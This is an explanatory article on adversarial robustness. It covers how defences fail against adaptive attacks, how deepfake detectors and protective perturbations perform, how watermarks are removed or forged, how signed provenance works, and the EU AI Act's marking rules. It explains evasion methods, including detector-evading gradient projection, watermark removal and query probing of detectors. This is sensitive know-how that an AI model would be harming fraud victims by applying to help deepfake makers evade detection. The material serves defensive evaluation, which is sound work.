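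Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven of them. They showed that a defence can hide useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens:

- The defence breaks the gradient, as rounding does. The attacker can use a smooth substitute for that step when computing slopes.
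- The defence makes the gradient random. The attacker can average over many random draws.
- The defence repeats a computation so often that the slopes become extremely large or small. The attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem to avoid this.

Purification was hard to test because it takes dozens of steps. According to *ADBM* (2024), computing the full gradient through all of them took too much memory, and earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure were insufficient. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under DiffBreak, an attack designed to defeat them. This figure is not directly comparable with DiffPure's 70.64%, because DiffBreak makes smooth changes and does not follow the usual limit on pixel changes. A newer purifier in *TARO* was much more robust.

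Cleaning methods that need less computation also fail. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten ways of detecting adversarial inputs in 2017. The attacker has to change the classifier's answer while keeping the detection score low. The method in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) removes from each step the part that would interfere with the other goal. If g is the classifier's gradient and h is the gradient of the detection score, the attacker moves along

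g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h

which, for a small enough step, changes the classifier's score but leaves the detection score nearly unchanged.

A recent ensemble defence failed in a similar way. "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several of the network's layers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Each row after projected gradient descent adds a technique to the row above.

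| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Perturbation computed on a version that simply averages the predictions | 32.6% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps and averaging, and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14%. All of these techniques already existed, so the defence's original test left out known methods.

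### Testing a defence properly

Developers who test a defence by attacking it need to check that the attack works before they conclude that the defence does. Zhang and colleagues modified a defended model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack originally used to test the defence found one for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to show that the model was robust.

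*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives two simpler checks. A multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. If either check fails, the defence may be masking its gradients.

Attack code can have errors too. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues accidentally used perturbations up to ten times larger than the allowed limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the mistake. Zhang's team now saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

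Croce and colleagues make defences easier to test by restricting which ones their leaderboard accepts. Defences must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. Even with these restrictions, AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 model MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would be the record. An adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the current leader.

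Small test sets also make estimates of robust accuracy less precise. *NADD* (2026) reports robust accuracy on only 512 images because adaptive attacks on purifiers need a lot of computation, and *TARO* used 64 images in each of three trials for its DiffBreak test. A result near 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 512 images and 11 with 64.

Adaptive attacks have traditionally required experts. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can write them without help, and treats this as hard but manageable for the models of early 2025. Models are much better at programming now, so developers can probably use agents to attack a new defence before relying on it.

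### Adversarially trained deepfake detectors

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested whether adversarial training helps deepfake detectors on unfamiliar videos. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a dataset with four kinds of face manipulation, then tested them on other videos from that dataset and on Celeb-DF, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method.

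The three attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and FPBA, which targets both pixels and frequencies. All had a perturbation budget of 9/255. For adversarial training, the researchers replaced 20% of the training images with attacked ones. The table shows the average share of attacked test images that the detectors misclassified, including any they would have misclassified without an attack. "Same design" means the researchers computed the perturbation on an undefended detector with the target's architecture.

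| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
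| All three, computed on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Every kind of adversarial training in the table helped on the familiar dataset, but most kinds increased errors on Celeb-DF. The evidence of harm is strongest for the fast gradient sign method. For projected gradient descent, the average error rate rose, but the paper's second measure, the relative reduction in successful attacks, shows a slight improvement.

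Despite the 1.1% figure, the detector may not resist an adaptive attack. The test used perturbations computed on undefended detectors, whereas an adaptive attacker would compute new ones on the adversarially trained detector.

The detectors may also have learned to recognise particular attacks instead of becoming generally robust. After training on projected gradient descent, they misclassified at most 0.3% of images altered by that attack, but 7% to 43% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method, which is normally weaker. When Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third, error rates on familiar data were 30% to 36% against perturbations from the same design. The researchers suspect that the detectors overfitted to traces left by the training attacks.

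This might explain why adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images so little. On FaceForensics++, the average AUC for these images was 0.954 before training and between 0.943 and 0.955 after it. On Celeb-DF, it rose slightly, from 0.798 to at least 0.817. A detector that had stopped using faint traces would probably have lost more accuracy.

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) tries to improve the training data instead. It confirms that seven recent detectors do much worse under attack, and reports substantial gains in robustness from training on more varied content and a wider range of high-quality generators, without any adversarial images. These gains are against known attacks and might shrink if an attacker adapts to the new detectors.

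### Robustness against new generators

The classes in image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have stayed the same for years, so researchers can keep improving robustness on them. In deepfake detection, the "fake" class changes whenever somebody releases a new generator. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes detectors' errors on unfamiliar fakes to training data that cover only a small part of what generators can produce.

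Fakes from a new generator can also evade a detector with much smaller perturbations. On the linear detector, the familiar fake needed a perturbation of just over 5/255, but a new fake that scores only +0.5 would need less than 1/255. Adversarial training protects images close to the training images, and fakes from a new generator may not be close to them.

Developers can retrain the detector on the new fakes, but they would have to repeat the computationally intensive attack on each training image. They may also have few examples at first, and Schmidt and colleagues found that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. *Where Detectors Fail* proposes obtaining useful examples sooner by steering a generator towards images near the detector's decision boundary, then training the detector on them. This improved detection of fakes from unseen generators, but developers would still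 need to run new adaptive attacks on the retrained detector to learn whether it is also more robust.

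## Signals placed in media in advance: protective perturbations, watermarks and signatures

Preparing media before any fraud occurs can make deepfake detection easier or unnecessary. Someone who publishes a photo can alter it so that deepfake tools fail on it. The maker of a generator can hide a mark in everything the generator produces, and a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin.

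### Protective perturbations

A protective perturbation is an adversarial example aimed at the deepfake maker's model. PhotoGuard, an early version for images, comes from *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Its creators accepted that nobody can rule out malicious editing completely, and aimed to make it more expensive. Before publishing a photo x, its owner solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y‖² over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

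where f is the diffusion model that the deepfake maker is expected to use and y is an unrelated picture of the owner's choice, such as a plain grey one. The owner finds δ by projected gradient descent, as an attacker would. If it works, edits of the photo look obviously wrong. Against a face-swap tool that needs only one photo, the natural target would be the encoder, because a wrong identity embedding gives the swap the wrong face.

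Yu, Zhai and Zhang applied the same idea to voice cloning in 2023 with AntiFake. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), a later method, assumes that a verifier such as a bank holds a genuine recording of the customer, x_enr. In simplified notation, the customer looks for a change Δ to each published recording x that listeners will not notice and that gives

S(G(E(x + Δ), c), x_enr) < T

Here E computes the voice embedding, G is the cloning model, c is the text it reads out, and S is the verifier's similarity score, with threshold T. The bank would then reject the clone, but an employee on the phone might still accept it, since a clone that scores just below T can sound very much like the victim.

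*SafeSpeech* (2025) identifies two gaps in AntiFake and similar methods. These methods protect against tools that clone a voice from a single clip, but not against an attacker who has more recordings and fine-tunes a model on them. They also leave the attacker with clear, natural speech in a different voice, which could still be used to impersonate a lawyer whom an employee has never heard, though not a chief executive whom the employee knows. *SafeSpeech* therefore tries to degrade both the likeness to the speaker and the quality of the speech, even after fine-tuning.

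### The publisher moves first

In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker has the last move, because the model is already in use when the attacker computes a perturbation against it. Protective perturbations reverse the order. The publisher chooses δ first, and the deepfake maker then picks a tool. To be safe, the publisher would have to

maximise over δ the smallest value of D(G, x + δ) over all tools G

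where D measures how badly a tool fails on the protected photo. The tools include those that developers will release years later, which the publisher cannot test. A bank can replace a weak detector, but nobody can update a photo that strangers have already copied. The deepfake maker can also work in private, looking at each result and trying again, without any limit on attempts.

One unprotected photo may be all that the deepfake maker needs. Suppose that a protection works on 90% of photos and that someone has published ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten photos resist is

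0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

so the deepfake maker finds a usable one 65% of the time. Photos that friends posted or that an employer published years ago make this worse.

Purification, which cleans an input with a generative model, also works against protective perturbations. *De-AntiFake* (2025) tested it on protected voices. Existing purifiers removed much of the protection but left distortions that made the clones worse. A purifier designed to remove voice protection did better. Protection may therefore still hinder a deepfake maker who uses a standard purifier carelessly.

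The evidence on images is more discouraging. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can defeat the protections, so an attacker no longer needs specialist software. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that PhotoGuard-type perturbations, even those designed to transfer between models, were ineffective against commercial editing services. It proposes misleading the service's content filter instead, so the service refuses to edit the photo. This approach can't stop a fraudster who runs a tool without a filter.

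Other recent work makes protection faster. *Silence-the-Mimic* shortens the computation for each recording, and *Enkidu* (2025) uses a universal perturbation that can protect speech in real time. That would let people protect their speech in online meetings, which fraudsters might record. But the publisher still has to add the perturbation before the attacker decides how to respond to it.

### How a watermark works

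A watermark detector has an easier task than a deepfake detector, because it looks for a pattern that the generator's maker chose rather than for accidental traces of synthesis.

In a simple invented scheme, a secret key determines a pattern w of 150,528 random signs, one for each value in a 224 × 224 colour image. The generator raises a pixel value by one brightness step where the sign is +1 and lowers it by one step where the sign is −1. To test an image, the detector computes

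z = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − m) / (s√n)

where n is the number of values, m their mean and s their standard deviation. The secret signs have nothing to do with the content of an unmarked image, so the terms mostly cancel and z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. In a marked image, each value adds a small push in the same direction, which raises z by about √n / s. If s is 50 brightness steps, the increase is

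√150,528 / 50 ≈ 7.8

With a threshold of 4.75, the detector wrongly flags about one unmarked image in a million and misses about one marked image in 770. The same arithmetic let an attacker move the linear deepfake detector's score with changes too small to see.

A watermark's false-alarm rate follows from the randomness of the key, so it holds even for kinds of picture the developers never tested, whereas a deepfake detector's rate may not.

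Many newer watermarking schemes use one neural network to hide a message in the image and another to read it. If the message has 100 bits and the detector requires at least 75 to match, about one in 3.5 million unmarked images will pass by chance, assuming the bits read from them are random.

*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes watermarks found mainly in an image's fine detail from "semantic" ones, which are part of its smoother, larger structures. Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark, puts a ring-shaped pattern into the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The detector estimates that noise from the finished image and measures how closely it matches the pattern.

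### Removing and forging watermarks

A watermark detector is a classifier with a score and a threshold, so an attacker can try to make it err in either direction. Evasion lowers a marked fake's score below the threshold, while forgery raises an authentic photo's score above it, so that the photo appears to come from a generator.

UnMarker, which Kassis and Hengartner published in 2025, is the best-known study of watermark removal. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* later compared it with general-purpose models on Tree-Ring watermarked images generated from 100 prompts. One version of UnMarker changed the images very little, but the detector still recognised about 96% of them. A stronger version reduced this to 18%, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reduced it to 56%. Because the sample was small, the 18% and 56% figures each have a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 percentage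 points, but the difference between them is clear.

According to *DeMark* (2026), removing a watermark with UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and can take up to five minutes per image. That delay hardly matters for a portrait on a forged document, but treating each frame of a ten-second video separately, at 30 frames a second, could take 25 hours, and doing so in a live call would be impossible. *DeMark* presents a newer attack that aims to preserve quality, so these drawbacks may not last.

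*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* responds to UnMarker by placing both kinds of watermark in the same image. An adaptive attack might still defeat the combination.

A forged watermark would rarely help someone pass a face check, because it makes an image look more suspicious. It could help someone discredit a real recording, such as when a suspect claims a video is AI-generated. It could also cause a bank to reject an honest customer's selfie.

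The public needs access to a watermark detector to check the media they receive, but attackers can use its answers to test whether they have removed or forged a watermark. Rate limits slow attackers down, as in other query attacks, but an attacker may need only a few answers to confirm that a removal has worked.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a present one. Suppose that 10% of the videos a bank sets aside for review are fake, and that 30% of those fakes carry a mark that the bank can read. If a video has no mark, the probability that it is fake falls only from 10% to

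(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

Fraudsters would reduce the value of the test further by choosing tools that add no mark.

### Signed provenance

C2PA, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record to a file instead of hiding a pattern in it. The record can identify the camera or program that made the file and list later edits, and it contains a cryptographic hash of the content. The camera or program signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links that key to a company or device.

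A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the record and that the content has not changed since, but not that the statements in the record are true. A signing camera pointed at a deepfake on a screen would produce a validly signed photograph of it, and a thief who obtained the key could sign any content.

A missing signature proves almost nothing, because many honest devices and programs do not sign their files. Even when a file is signed, the signed record can be lost before the file reaches the viewer. Mondaq, a legal-news site, notes that metadata can be lost when people copy, reformat or re-upload content. A screenshot also creates a new file without the original record. If a platform strips the record from an AI-generated video, viewers get no warning that anything is missing. A genuine news photograph can lose its proof of origin in the same way.

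Signatures and watermarks have complementary strengths. An attacker can easily delete a signed record but cannot move it to a different image, because the hash will not match. A watermark is harder to delete because it is part of the picture, but a forger may be able to add it to a picture that the generator never made.

### A live call and an identity video

The table shows how the three methods apply to the two kinds of fraud: a deepfake call to an employee, and a deepfake video submitted to a bank's face check.

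| Method | Live call to an employee | Submitted identity video |
|---|---|---|
| Protective perturbation | Can spoil the likeness if the fraudster has only protected recordings | Can spoil the likeness if the fraudster has only protected photos |
| Watermark | Helps if the tool adds one and the calling software checks for it | Helps if the tool adds one and the bank checks for it |
| Signed provenance | Little help unless the calling system verifies each device | Strong if the bank accepts only signed video from a trusted camera |

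During the call, the employee hears or sees a stream and usually has no file to check. A voice watermark would also have to survive the telephone line, and the employee's phone or meeting software would have to run the right detector during the conversation. The Arup employee would have needed such a tool before agreeing to the first transfer. Calling back on a known number works without a watermark or detector.

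A bank is in a better position because it receives a file and can run several detectors before deciding. Checking for watermarks should catch some careless fraudsters with little effort. Protective perturbations help less, since a fraudster may have a photo from a stolen identity document, which the victim had no chance to protect. Customers should also avoid giving the bank a protected photo or recording as the reference, because the bank's encoder might encode it incorrectly.

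Signed provenance has an advantage over watermarks because the bank can require it. Fraudsters can avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that doesn't add them, but the bank can reject any media without the required signature. Trusted capture relies on this principle, though presentation attacks remain possible.

### The EU's marking and labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who put AI systems on the market, to ensure that synthetic images, video, audio and text carry machine-readable marks and can be detected as artificial. It requires deployers, who use AI systems professionally, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

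The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That extension has ended, so the duty now covers older systems as well as new ones. The extension never applied to deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. For images, audio and video, it generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata criteria, although the code does not name it. Providers who sign the code also agree to:

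- offer a detector free of charge, although smaller providers may charge for heavy use;
- test whether marks survive ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and recording from a loudspeaker;
- assess resistance to attackers who remove, alter or copy marks;
- make their watermark detectors work with those of other providers by 2 February 2027.

The code calls for low error rates but sets no numerical limit, so two compliant watermarks could differ considerably in strength. Until providers connect their detectors, a bank may have to query several to check one video.

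Joining the code is voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. Companies that sign can rely on it to show compliance, while others must justify their own methods. On 18 November, the Commission listed 103 signatories to the provider section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

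The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the law applies, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. They list face replacement and realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the changes that require marking. Their interpretation of "deep fake" also covers a realistic person who does not exist, such as an invented bank customer.

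Providers may leave live content unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records or shares the content, and the people exposed to it know that it is AI-generated. The examples are video games and virtual reality. A fraudulent call would not qualify, since the victim believes that the person is real.

People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons do not have to label them, although the tool's provider must mark the output. The guidelines treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. A career fraudster would therefore probably be legally required to tell victims about the deepfake, but someone willing to commit fraud has little reason to comply.

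Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no marking duty under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but a platform that strips a C2PA record does not breach Article 50. Platforms may have duties under other EU laws.

Marking is harder to ensure with open-source generators. Complete systems must comply even if they are free, but the duty does not cover separate components, such as a model that users build into their own software. Users who run an open tool on their own computer may also be able to switch off its marking. If the tool signs its output, the signing key may be on that computer too, and the code acknowledges that providers cannot always protect it there. Fraudsters can also keep using copies they downloaded before the rules applied.
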